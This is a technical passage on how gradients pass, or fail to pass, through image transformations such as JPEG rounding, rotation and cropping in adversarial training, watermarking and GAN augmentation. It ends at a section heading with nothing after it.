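# Gradient flow through non-differentiable input transformations in adversarial training

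## Why an image transformation can stop a gradient during adversarial training

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A training program scores the network's output with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Many systems that produce images include an ordinary image transformation in this loop, such as compression, cropping, resizing, blurring or passing the picture through a video codec. For example, an invisible watermark should be readable after a social media platform has compressed the picture, so the training program compresses each marked picture before a second network tries to read the mark.

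Some image transformations have no usable derivative, so the gradient of the reading network's error cannot pass back through them to train the network that writes the mark. Adversarial training of classifiers has the same problem, because it uses gradients to find attacks.

### The chain rule through generator, transformation and model

Take three parts in a row. A generator $G$ with weights $\theta$ (any trained network that outputs an image, or a change to one) produces an image $u$. A transformation $T$ turns $u$ into $v$. A model $M$ with weights $\phi$ reads $v$, and the loss $L$ scores its answer. The gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$ is a list of partial derivatives, one per weight, and the chain rule breaks it into factors:

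$$\nabla_\theta L = J_G^{\top}\, J_T^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works through this product from right to left. It starts with the effect of each transformed pixel on the loss, then multiplies by the transformation's Jacobian, $J_T$, and then by the generator's Jacobian. $J_T$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output pixel $i$ changes with input pixel $j$. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels it would have almost 39 billion entries, so software never writes it out. Instead, each operation in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX has a backward rule, which is code that converts the gradient at the operation's output into the gradient at its input.

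A toy example with one weight shows what can go wrong. Let the generator output $u = 3w$, let the transformation round $u$ to the nearest whole number $v$, and let the loss be $(v-5)^2$. At $w = 1.1$, the generator outputs 3.3, which rounds to 3 and gives a loss of 4. The derivatives are −4 for the loss, 0 for the rounding and 3 for the generator, so their product is 0 and gradient descent leaves $w$ unchanged. Yet increasing $w$ to 1.2 would give 3.6, which rounds to 4 and reduces the loss to 1. The zero is the exact derivative rather than a software error, because a small enough change in $w$ doesn't affect the loss, but it is useless for training.

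The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights $\phi$ does not include $J_T$. Computing it requires the transformed image $v$, but not how $v$ would change if $u$ were different, so $T$ can be any program when training the weights of a network that comes after it in the forward pass. But anything before $T$ can learn from the loss only through a gradient that passes through $T$.

### Adversarial training and the search inside it

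Adversarial examples are inputs that look normal to a person but that a classifier gets wrong, usually because someone has added a small, calculated change. Adversarial training uses such inputs as training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\phi,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

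Here $x$ is an image from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ its correct label, and $S$ the set of allowed perturbations, typically all those that change no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner attack. The usual way to approximate it is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\phi, x^t, y)\right)$$

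Each round moves every pixel by a step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then pulls the result back inside the allowed set. (The method is called descent because it lowers the negative loss.) For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that an attack of $K$ steps needs $K+1$ forward and backward passes per batch, where ordinary training needs one, so seven steps require eight times as many passes.

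Adversarial training can make a network much more robust. When Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier with a single gradient step, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%. Their adversarially trained network was still 95.6% accurate under a one-step attack and 89.3% accurate under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

Once the search ends, the program treats $x+\delta$ as a fixed training image and updates the classifier's weights as usual, without backpropagating through the search. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the function is continuously differentiable and the search finds an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

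Unlike the weight update, the attack needs a gradient that passes through the transformation. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, so a pixel with zero gradient does not move. If a transformation with a zero Jacobian comes before the classifier, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the network trains on images altered only by the random noise that initialized the search.

"Adversarial training" can also mean training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator trains against a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. This involves no search for a perturbation. Watermarking papers mix the usages. *MBRS* (Jia, Fang and Zhang, 2021) applies the phrase both to GANs and to training through a layer of image distortions such as compression. Random distortions of that kind are closer to data augmentation, which, as Mucsányi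 and colleagues point out, uses no knowledge of the model, whereas an inner attack depends on the model's current weights. This difference affects how hard the training examples are, but the chain rule applies in both cases, so a generator upstream of a random distortion needs a gradient through it, just as an attack does.

### Four obstacles

The term "non-differentiable" covers several problems, but papers on compression often use it without further explanation. According to *Towards Robust Data Hiding Against (JPEG) Compression* (2021), quantisation, the rounding of values to a coarser scale, is only one of many reasons compression is non-differentiable.

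Rounding is the simplest example of a function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. It is flat between one half-integer and the next, so backpropagation multiplies the gradient by zero and passes a zero gradient to everything before the rounding step.

Jumps cause a separate problem, even though rounding has them too. The slope on either side of a jump contains no information about it. The derivative is also undefined at the jump itself, but a program almost never lands exactly there. Suppose some code lets a pixel value run past 255 and wrap round to 0. The slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so the gradient looks normal, but it points towards "brighter" right up to the value where white turns black.

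Missing backward code is a software problem, not a mathematical one. A video codec is usually a separate program, so the training framework has no record of the operations it performs. JPEG can block the gradient in this way as well as by rounding. *Achieving Resolution-Agnostic DNN-based Image Watermarking* (2024) attributes the lost gradient to saving and re-reading the image file. Re-implementing the operation sometimes solves the problem. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) re-implemented JPEG compression and decompression in JAX because the code in common libraries was not directly differentiable. A re-implementation supplies the backward code, but the rounding remains, and someone still has to choose a derivative for it.

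The last obstacle is the length of the computation, which can stop a gradient even when every operation is differentiable. A diffusion model generates or cleans up an image over many passes through a large network. Backpropagation has to store intermediate results from these passes, so its memory use grows with their number until it exceeds what the hardware has. Even with enough memory, the product of so many Jacobians can shrink towards zero or blow up. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, observed this in defences that feed a network's output back in as its next input, which amounts to one extremely deep network.

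"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" divides these problems into three types. Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, because of rounding, discontinuities or missing gradient code. Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in long chains of operations. Stochastic gradients arise when the transformation is random, so a single draw gives a poor estimate of the average gradient. The remedy is to average over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation.

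### Where JPEG loses the gradient

JPEG deserves a closer look because it is the transformation that most of this research tries to survive. CCITT (1992), the telecommunications body that published the standard, defined the core of it as arithmetic on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. In order, an image goes through these steps on its way into a JPEG file and out again:

| Step | What happens to the values | Derivative |
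|---|---|---|
| Colour conversion | A matrix turns red, green and blue into one brightness and two colour channels | Constant |
| Colour downsampling (optional) | An average replaces each 2 by 2 square of colour values | Constant |
| Level shift | Subtract 128 | 1 |
| Cosine transform | Each 8 by 8 block becomes 64 frequency coefficients | Constant |
| Division | Divide each coefficient by its entry in a quantisation table | Constant |
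| Rounding | Go to the nearest integer | Zero almost everywhere |
| Entropy coding and decoding | Pack the integers into a file and recover them exactly | None needed |
| Multiplication | Multiply by the same table entry | Constant |
| Inverse cosine transform and level shift | Return to pixels and add 128 | Constant |
| Clamp | Cut values to the range 0 to 255 | 1 inside the range, 0 outside |
| Colour upsampling and conversion | Return to full-size red, green and blue | Constant |

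The constant derivatives come from the linearity of the steps. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) describes the colour conversion and the cosine transform as matrix multiplications and the downsampling as average pooling, all of them routine for a neural network library. The cosine transform looks more forbidding than it is:

$$S_{vu} = \tfrac14\, C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{yx}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

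Here $s_{yx}$ is a pixel after the level shift, and $C_u$ and $C_v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ when their index is 0, and 1 otherwise. Every coefficient is a weighted sum of the 64 pixels. Entropy coding does involve discrete logic, but it can be ignored here because it is lossless and comes after quantisation. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) therefore skipped it when simulating JPEG.

That leaves rounding. With table entry $Q$, the encoder stores $\mathrm{round}(S/Q)$ and the decoder returns

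$$R = Q\cdot\mathrm{round}(S/Q)$$

The two factors of $Q$ cancel in the derivative, so $dR/dS$ equals the derivative of the rounding function at $S/Q$, which is 0 except at the jumps. For example, if a coefficient is 37 and its table entry is 16, the quotient is about 2.31, the encoder stores 2, and the decoder returns 32. The decoder returns 32 for every coefficient between 24 and 40, and 48 just above 40. A real decoder also rounds the finished pixels to whole numbers, which stops the gradient again, though the steps are much finer.

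JPEG quantization table entries tend to be larger for high frequencies, which encode fine detail, and a lower quality factor makes them larger still. With an entry of 100, rounding turns every coefficient between −50 and 50 into zero. Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *MetaCloak-JPEG* that only 56.5% of the high-frequency energy survived at quality factor 50, against at least 95% in the lowest bands. A generator could in principle learn to put its signal where the table entries are small, but to learn this it would need the gradient that rounding sets to zero.

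The same researchers measured that gradient through standard JPEG and found that its norm was exactly 0.000, with a value of zero at every pixel. When they used the straight-through estimator, which replaces the derivative of rounding with 1 in the backward pass, every pixel received a non-zero gradient, and the norms ranged from $10^4$ to $10^9$. This confirms that rounding blocked the gradient. However, a large norm doesn't show that the gradient points in a useful direction, and their paper is a proof of concept on four face images.

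Some transformations have no such step. Mucsányi and colleagues note that cropping only selects pixels and rescaling is linear, so a gradient passes through both without special treatment.

### Three layouts

In watermarking, an embedder writes a message into an image, a random transformation alters the image, and an extractor reads the message back. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a common design in which the embedder produces a faint pattern $\delta$ and the marked image is $x_w = x_o + \alpha\delta$, where $x_o$ is the original image and $\alpha$ is the strength. Two losses train the embedder. The extraction loss compares the extracted message with the embedded one, so its gradient has to pass through the transformation to reach the embedder's weights. The perceptual loss compares $x_w$ with $x_o$ directly, so its gradient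 reaches the embedder without passing through the transformation.

Because of this split, the extractor keeps learning when the transformation is real JPEG, since it comes after the compression. Jia and colleagues calculate that the embedder gets a gradient of exactly zero from the extraction loss. It still gets a normal gradient from the image-quality losses, including the one from their discriminator, which receives the marked image before compression. They argue that this would likely produce the best visual quality and the worst robustness, because the embedder may never learn to embed anything. Their argument is based on the equations rather than an experiment, but nothing else seems likely to make the embedder put a message in the image. One alternative is to freeze the embedder and continue training only the extractor, which, according to *A Brief Yet In-Depth Survey of Deep Learning-Based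 Image Watermarking* (2023), allows training to include non-differentiable distortions.

A protective perturbation slightly alters a photograph before publication and is meant to stop an image generator from learning from it. The perturbation comes first, then the transformation, then a fixed model. Fardin and colleagues defend against DreamBooth, a technique that teaches a diffusion model a person's face from four to eight pictures. They run PGD on the pixels, with steps of 0.5/255 and a limit of 8/255, to raise the diffusion model's loss on the compressed photograph. The pixels need the gradient, and if a network produces the perturbation, its weights need it too. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed during the step, so they need no gradient, but the gradient must still pass through the model and the transformation to reach the pixels. Between steps, Fardin and colleagues also refine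 a stand-in for the attacker's model by training it on compressed pictures, and that training would work with ordinary JPEG.

When a purifier defends a classifier, the image passes through the attack, the transformation, the purifier and then the classifier. The purifier is a generator that removes adversarial perturbations. Optimizing the attacker's pixels requires a gradient through the transformation, the purifier and the classifier. Training the purifier's weights requires a gradient through only the classifier, which is an ordinary differentiable network. Training the classifier's weights doesn't require a gradient through the transformation or the purifier. Unlike a watermark embedder, a purifier can therefore train its own weights on images that have undergone real compression, without a workaround for the missing gradient.

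A broken gradient harms adversarial training indirectly. The model trains on the examples that the inner attack finds, and an attack with a broken gradient finds few strong ones. The training loss then falls because the examples are easy. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar failure without any transformation. When they trained with a one-step attack and a large $\varepsilon$, the networks overfitted to the attack's narrow range of examples and had no robustness against PGD.

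## Exact gradients through random geometric and colour changes

Unlike rounding, many changes people make to published pictures have useful derivatives. A training program can compute the exact gradient through rotation, resizing, cropping, brightening and blurring. However, the program usually picks the angle or crop at random each time, so one draw gives only a noisy estimate of the average gradient. An exact gradient also does not guarantee that a generator learns the right thing, as experiments with GANs showed in 2020.

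### Bilinear sampling

To rotate an image, software goes through the pixels of the output and works out where in the input each one comes from. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, built this procedure into a network layer that learns to crop and straighten its own input. For output pixel $i$ at position $(x_i^t, y_i^t)$, the source position is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ y_i \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a_{11} & a_{12} & a_{13} \\ a_{21} & a_{22} & a_{23} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_i^t \\ y_i^t \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

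These six numbers cover rotation, scaling, skewing, shifting and cropping in any combination. A change of perspective takes eight.

The source position usually falls between pixels. Bilinear sampling then takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. If $U_{nm}$ is the input pixel in row $n$ and column $m$, the output pixel is

$$V_i = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} U_{nm}\,\max(0,\,1-|x_i-m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|y_i-n|)$$

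and its derivative with respect to one input pixel is that pixel's weight:

$$\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial U_{nm}} = \max(0,\,1-|x_i-m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|y_i-n|)$$

Suppose the source position is column 10.3, row 20.6. The pixel at column 10, row 20 has weight 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and its three neighbours have weights of 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18. Every other pixel has weight 0. If the loss has a gradient of 2 at the output pixel, the backward pass adds 0.56, 0.24, 0.84 and 0.36 to the gradients of these four input pixels. *Universal Correspondence Network* (2016) gives the same derivative in a shorter form, $(x_1-x)(y_1-y)$, where $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the coordinates of the diagonally opposite neighbour.

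The weights depend on the angle but not on the colours, so once the program has drawn an angle, the rotation is a linear function of the pixels and its Jacobian is exact.

Jaderberg and colleagues also needed the derivative with respect to the source position, because their network learns which rotation to apply. That derivative jumps whenever the source position crosses a pixel. A pipeline that draws its angles at random doesn't need it, so nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies the closest pixel, works there. Its derivative with respect to the copied pixel is 1, even though its derivative with respect to the angle is zero almost everywhere. The same distinction applies to most image transformations. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) mostly uses transformations that are differentiable in the pixels but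 not in their own settings, so it tunes the settings with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that needs no gradient.

When an image shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, each output pixel stands for a block of 16 input pixels, but bilinear sampling reads at most four of them. The rest get a gradient of zero, and fine detail turns into false patterns (aliasing). Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) avoided most of this in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* by enlarging the image, transforming it at the higher resolution and filtering it back down.

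Exact gradients are available even for three-dimensional rendering. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to paint a plastic turtle so that a classifier would mistake it for a rifle from any viewpoint. For a fixed pose and lighting, each rendered pixel is a linear combination of pixels in the texture $u$, plus a constant, so the rendering is $Mu + b$. Their renderer had no backward pass, so they modified it to report which texture coordinates each screen pixel used, built $M$ and $b$ from that, and differentiated the formula.

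### Colour, blur, noise and missing pixels

Brightening adds a constant to every pixel, so its derivative is 1. Changing contrast, saturation or hue mixes a pixel's red, green and blue values. Karras and colleagues combine all these changes into one 4 by 4 matrix that multiplies every pixel, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the matrix's transpose. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so the backward pass spreads each output pixel's gradient over the same neighbourhood with the same weights.

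If additive noise $\eta$ doesn't depend on $u$, the derivative of $v = u + \eta$ with respect to $u$ is 1. The noise changes the downstream network's input, and therefore the gradient that network returns, but the addition passes that gradient back unchanged.

A mask multiplies the image pixel by pixel, $v = m \odot u$, where $m$ is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for removed pixels. The derivative of $v$ with respect to $u$ is $m$, so the gradient is exactly zero at every removed pixel. In a crop, the gradient is likewise zero at every pixel outside the frame.

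Zero is the correct derivative for a removed pixel because changing the pixel by any amount has no effect on the output, so no substitute derivative could improve on it. Rounding also has a zero derivative, even though larger changes to its input do change its output.

The generator still learns about every pixel as long as the mask moves. Cutout, a common augmentation, blanks a rectangle half as wide and half as high as the image, centred on a random point. The rectangle covers a pixel in the middle of the image in a quarter of the draws and a corner pixel in a sixteenth of them. In all other draws, the pixel gets a normal gradient. Training a watermark embedder against such masks encourages it to spread its message across the image, because any one region may be blanked.

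### Averaging over random draws

A perturbation that survives one particular rotation is of little use. Athalye and colleagues therefore proposed expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average loss over a whole distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[L(\phi,\, t(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

The gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients, as the later work on obfuscated gradients by Athalye and colleagues notes, so a program can estimate it by drawing $n$ transformations, differentiating through each one and taking the mean:

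$$\hat g_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\delta\, L(\phi,\, t_i(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The estimate is unbiased for any $n$, even $n = 1$. If the draws are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The typical error therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

In the turtle experiments, each step averaged over 40 poses, with up to 80% reused from the previous step because rendering took a lot of computation. The classifier labelled the printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The attack succeeded more often on flat images. For 1,000 of them, each under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, brightness change, noise and shift, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average.

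Small samples are especially harmful to PGD because it uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If a pixel's true average gradient is 1 and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5, one draw has the wrong sign 42% of the time, the average of 25 draws 16% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 2% of the time. An attack that uses too few draws therefore pushes many pixels in nearly random directions, which weakens the attack and makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

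*DRIFT* (2025) measured the size of this effect on a classifier with a randomised defence. Measured robust accuracy fell at every perturbation limit as the number of draws per step rose from 5 to 10 to 20. The total drop was 5.82 percentage points at a limit of 1/255 and about 19 points at limits of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 draws to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6.34 points, so 20 draws may not have been enough.

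Changing how the loss is computed can also reduce the variance, without more draws. Standard EOT computes the loss for every draw and then averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the classifier's raw scores over the draws, then applied a loss equal to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The gradients varied less, and the attack was consistently stronger for the same number of draws.

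Averaging can't remove all of the difficulty in attacking a randomised classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the attacker optimises against the average while each prediction uses one fresh random draw, so EOT resembles an attack transferred from one model to another. This is less of a problem when training a generator, because its designer wants to optimise the average over future crops and rotations.

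Generators also need fewer draws per image. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems that the error after $K$ steps of stochastic gradient descent is of order $1/K + \sigma/\sqrt{K}$. With $n$ draws per step, the noise term becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{nK}$, so doubling the steps reduces it as much as doubling the draws. Neural network losses aren't convex, but the same trade-off helps explain why generators are normally trained with one random transformation per image. A generator's weights average the noise over many images and thousands of steps, whereas a perturbation of a single image averages it over only a few steps.

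### What happens when the generator's update skips the transformation

GANs are a good test of where the transformation must be applied. A GAN's generator turns random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$, and *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) notes that it learns only through the discriminator's feedback. When training images are scarce, the discriminator memorises them. In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020), Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained a GAN called BigGAN on 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10. The discriminator soon recognised nearly 100% of the real images it had trained on, but its accuracy on a validation set fell below 30%. The generator then learned little about realistic images in general from the discriminator's gradients.

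The usual cure for memorising is data augmentation, which here means randomly transforming images before the discriminator sees them. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. One augments only the real images. Another augments real and generated images when updating the discriminator, but gives the discriminator plain generated images when updating the generator. Their own method, Differentiable Augmentation or DiffAugment, augments everything in both updates, so the generator's gradient passes through the transformation:

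$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[f_G\left(-D(T(G(z)))\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator and $f_G$ the generator's loss function. The transformations were shifts of up to an eighth of the image size, a cutout square half the image size, and random brightness, contrast and saturation. The score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a pretrained classifier. Lower is better. The comparison used BigGAN on all of CIFAR-10:

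| What the training program augments | Shift | Shift and cutout | Shift, cutout and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.59 | 9.59 | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 19.16 | 37.95 | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, discriminator update only | 100.13 | 114.14 | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, both updates (DiffAugment) | 9.04 | 8.70 | 8.59 |

Augmenting only the real images made the generator copy the augmentations, so its pictures had black squares and odd colours. Leaving the augmentation out of the generator's update was far worse. The discriminator classified augmented images with over 90% accuracy but identified fewer than 10% of unaugmented generated images as fake, so the generator could fool it without improving and learned almost nothing from it.

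These scores are strong evidence that the transformation belongs in the generator's update, but they don't isolate the effect of its gradient. In the failed version, the generator still received a valid gradient, but through images that the discriminator had never trained on. No version applied the augmentation to the generator's images and then blocked or approximated its derivative. The chain rule already implies that a complete block would leave the generator with a gradient of zero. The experiment shows that removing the transformation from the generator's path to avoid that problem can ruin training.

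The benefit of DiffAugment grows as data become scarce. On all of CIFAR-10, it improved BigGAN's FID from 9.59 to 8.70. With 20% of the images, FID improved from 21.58 to 14.04, and with 10%, from 39.78 to 22.40. When StyleGAN2 was trained on only 1,000 faces, DiffAugment improved its FID from 62.16 to 25.66. To test whether restraining the discriminator in another way would work as well, Zhao and colleagues greatly strengthened StyleGAN2's built-in regularisation, a penalty on steep discriminator gradients. On 10% of CIFAR-10, the best FID they reached this way was 26.87, against 14.50 with DiffAugment.

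### Augmentations that leak into generated images

With DiffAugment, the discriminator rarely receives an unaltered image, so the generator sometimes learns to produce altered ones. Karras and colleagues, who published the same basic idea in the same month, say that an augmentation "leaks" when this happens.

Suppose the program rotates every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability. The discriminator then cannot tell whether a face was upright or upside down before the rotation, because both kinds appear in all four orientations equally often. The gradient through each rotation is exact, but it does not push the generator to draw faces upright.

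Augmentations don't leak into the generated images under ideal training if their effect on the distribution of images is invertible. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the operator that turns a distribution of images into the distribution of their augmented versions, and let $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{x}$ be the distributions of real and generated images. Ideal training ends with $\mathcal{A}\mathbf{x} = \mathcal{A}\mathbf{y}$. If $\mathcal{A}$ is invertible, this implies $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{y}$, so the generator has to match the distribution of real images before augmentation. Otherwise, several distributions may satisfy the equation, and training can end at any of them.

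An augmentation can be invertible in this sense even if some individual images can't be restored. For example, turning 90% of images completely black destroys those images and blocks their gradients, but it doesn't leak, because the original distribution can still be recovered from the remaining 10%. The uniform rotation leaks even though it destroys no individual image. Differentiability and safety from leaks are therefore separate properties, and a GAN augmentation needs both.

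Random rotation is safe if the program sometimes skips it. If the program applies the rotation with probability $p$, an image keeps its orientation with probability $1 - \tfrac34 p$ and lands in each of the other three with probability $\tfrac14 p$. Karras and colleagues prove that such a mixture is invertible when the Fourier transform of these four probabilities contains no zeros. Here the transform has one value of 1 and three of $1-p$, so every $p$ below 1 is safe in theory. However, the augmentation preserves only a fraction $1-p$ of the difference between orientations, which is 15% at $p = 0.85$.

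In their training runs, generated images always faced the right way when $p$ was below about 0.85. Above that, the generator sometimes started with a wrong orientation and only partly corrected it, and near $p = 1$ the orientations were random. They suggest 0.8 as a practical limit. Some augmentations need no limit, including random scaling with factors from a log-normal distribution.

The best strength also depends on the amount of data. With 2,000 training images, strong augmentation worked best, while with 140,000 every kind of augmentation made the results worse. Karras and colleagues built on these findings with adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), which adjusts $p$ during training. ADA starts at $p = 0$ and tracks the average sign of the discriminator's output on real training images, which is 0 without overfitting and 1 when the discriminator classifies them all as real. Every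 four batches, ADA slightly raises $p$ if the average is above 0.6 and slightly lowers it if the average is below. On 1,336 faces from paintings and sculptures in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, ADA improved StyleGAN2's FID from 57.26 to 18.22.

However, the rule does not cap $p$. With 2,000 face photographs, it raised $p$ almost to 1, which is beyond the practical limit, and FID began to worsen once $p$ passed about 0.5.

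Leaking is mainly a problem for GANs because the generator learns what an image should look like only from the discriminator. A watermark embedder's perceptual loss would directly penalise a rotated or blacked-out output.

### GANs and few-step generators in 2025 and 2026

Both methods date from June 2020. A survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), still gives the rule behind them, which is to augment real and generated images in both updates with a differentiable transformation. ADA remains in use where data are scarce. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) used it to train twelve StyleGAN2 generators, one for each combination of tumour class and viewing plane, and kept the 0.6 target. It restricted the set of augmentations on the grounds that a high $p$ could lead the generators to produce side views of the head with no consistent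 orientation.

Other work augments internal representations instead of pixels. *Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2025) varies the images' features inside a network. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) augments latents, the compressed representations that many image generators produce before a decoder turns them into pixels. It uses a random shift of up to 30% followed by three random erasures, applying each of these four operations with probability 0.4. If the draws are independent, about 13% of the samples reach the discriminator unaltered. The shift uses nearest-neighbour sampling, so it copies values and passes their gradients back unchanged.

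Discriminators have also returned as a finishing step for diffusion models and as a way to train generators that need only one step. *ROAD* (2026), which uses adversarial training for one-step distillation, has both 2020 papers among its references. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) starts from a fully trained diffusion model and continues training with an added generator loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = w_{\text{gan}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-D(h(\hat y_0))\right]$$

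Here $\hat y_0$ is the model's prediction of the clean image, and $h$ converts it into the discriminator's input. Since $h$ lies between the generator and the discriminator, gradients must pass through it, as they must through the augmentations in DiffAugment.

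## Smooth replacements for rounding and JPEG compression

A generator can learn from the exact derivative of a rotation or a crop, but the exact derivative of JPEG compression is zero almost everywhere because of the rounding step. One remedy replaces rounding with a similar function that has a nonzero slope, in both the forward and the backward pass. The gradient is then exact for the modified compression, which differs slightly from the compression the published picture will go through.

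### Formulas for rounding

In 2017, Shin and Song wanted adversarial images that would still fool a classifier after compression. Their replacement, which is still in use, adds the cube of the rounding error to the rounded value:

$$r(x) = \mathrm{round}(x) + (x-\mathrm{round}(x))^3, \qquad r'(x) = 3\,(x-\mathrm{round}(x))^2$$

Here $x$ is a coefficient after division by its table entry. The rounding error never exceeds 0.5, so its cube never exceeds 0.125. The derivative is 0 at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them. The function is not strictly smooth, because it jumps from 0.125 to 0.875 at $x = 0.5$.

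A sine wave removes the jump:

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}, \qquad r'(x) = 1-\cos(2\pi x)$$

This function increases continuously from each whole number to the next, with a derivative of 0 at the whole numbers and 2 halfway between them. However, it approximates rounding much less accurately. Just below $x = 0.5$, it returns almost 0.5, while rounding returns 0.

The rounding error is a sawtooth wave, so a Fourier series can approximate it as a sum of sine waves:

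$$r_K(x) = x + \sum_{k=1}^{K} (-1)^k\,\frac{\sin(2k\pi x)}{k\pi}$$

More terms bring the function closer to rounding. *Invertible Image Signal Processing*, which trained a network to recover raw camera data from JPEG images, treats $K$ as a trade-off between accuracy and computation. But more terms do not bring the derivative closer to zero. It has the closed form

$$r_K'(x) = \frac{\sin\left((2K+1)\,\pi\,(x-\tfrac12)\right)}{\sin\left(\pi\,(x-\tfrac12)\right)}$$

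which swings between positive and negative values of at least about 1 in size, however large $K$ is. With ten terms, the derivative is 1 at $x = 0.2$ and −1 at $x = 0.25$.

A fourth option is to add uniform random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of rounding, as neural image codecs often do in training. The derivative with respect to $x$ is 1. The noise has the same range as rounding error but, unlike rounding error, doesn't depend on $x$. It therefore usually makes two equal coefficients different, even though they would round to the same number.

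### One coefficient under each formula

Take a coefficient of 12 with a table entry of 60. Division gives 0.2, the formula replaces the rounding, and the decoder multiplies the result by 60:

| Rounding step | Decoded value | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | 0 | 0 |
| Cubic | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Sine | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| Fourier series, 10 terms | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Uniform noise | Between −18 and 42 | 1 |

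(A straight-through estimator would return 0 with a derivative of 1.)

Suppose this coefficient belongs to a watermarked image, and the extractor would make fewer errors if the decoded value were higher. With real rounding, the embedder gets no gradient from this coefficient, but with the cubic it gets 12% of the extractor's gradient. This gradient favors raising the coefficient and strengthens as the coefficient grows, with the derivative reaching 0.65 at 28. Beyond 30, real JPEG returns 60 instead of 0, so following the gradient leads towards a change that survives compression. The sine gives a larger gradient throughout, with a derivative that reaches 2 at 30.

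The ten-term Fourier series passes on the whole gradient when the coefficient is 12, but its derivative falls to zero near 12.9 and then turns negative. An embedder taking small steps would therefore get stuck near 12.9, even though the extractor requires a coefficient above 30.

The cubic and the sine both give very little gradient to coefficients near zero. At a value of 1.2, the derivative is about 0.001 for the cubic and 0.008 for the sine. Photographs have many such coefficients at high frequencies, where the table entries are large. A small derivative is reasonable there, since real JPEG would erase small changes, but it gives the embedder no signal that a large change would survive.

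A continuous function that follows rounding has to rise by 1 between consecutive whole numbers, so its derivative averages 1. The more closely it follows rounding, the more of that rise happens in a narrow band around the halfway point, and coefficients outside the band receive almost no gradient. For example, the steep sigmoid $\sigma(60(x-\tfrac12))$, for $x$ between 0 and 1, has a derivative of less than one millionth at $x = 0.2$. The cubic avoids this problem because three quarters of its rise happens in a jump, which doesn't contribute to the derivative.

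### Dropping coefficients instead of rounding them

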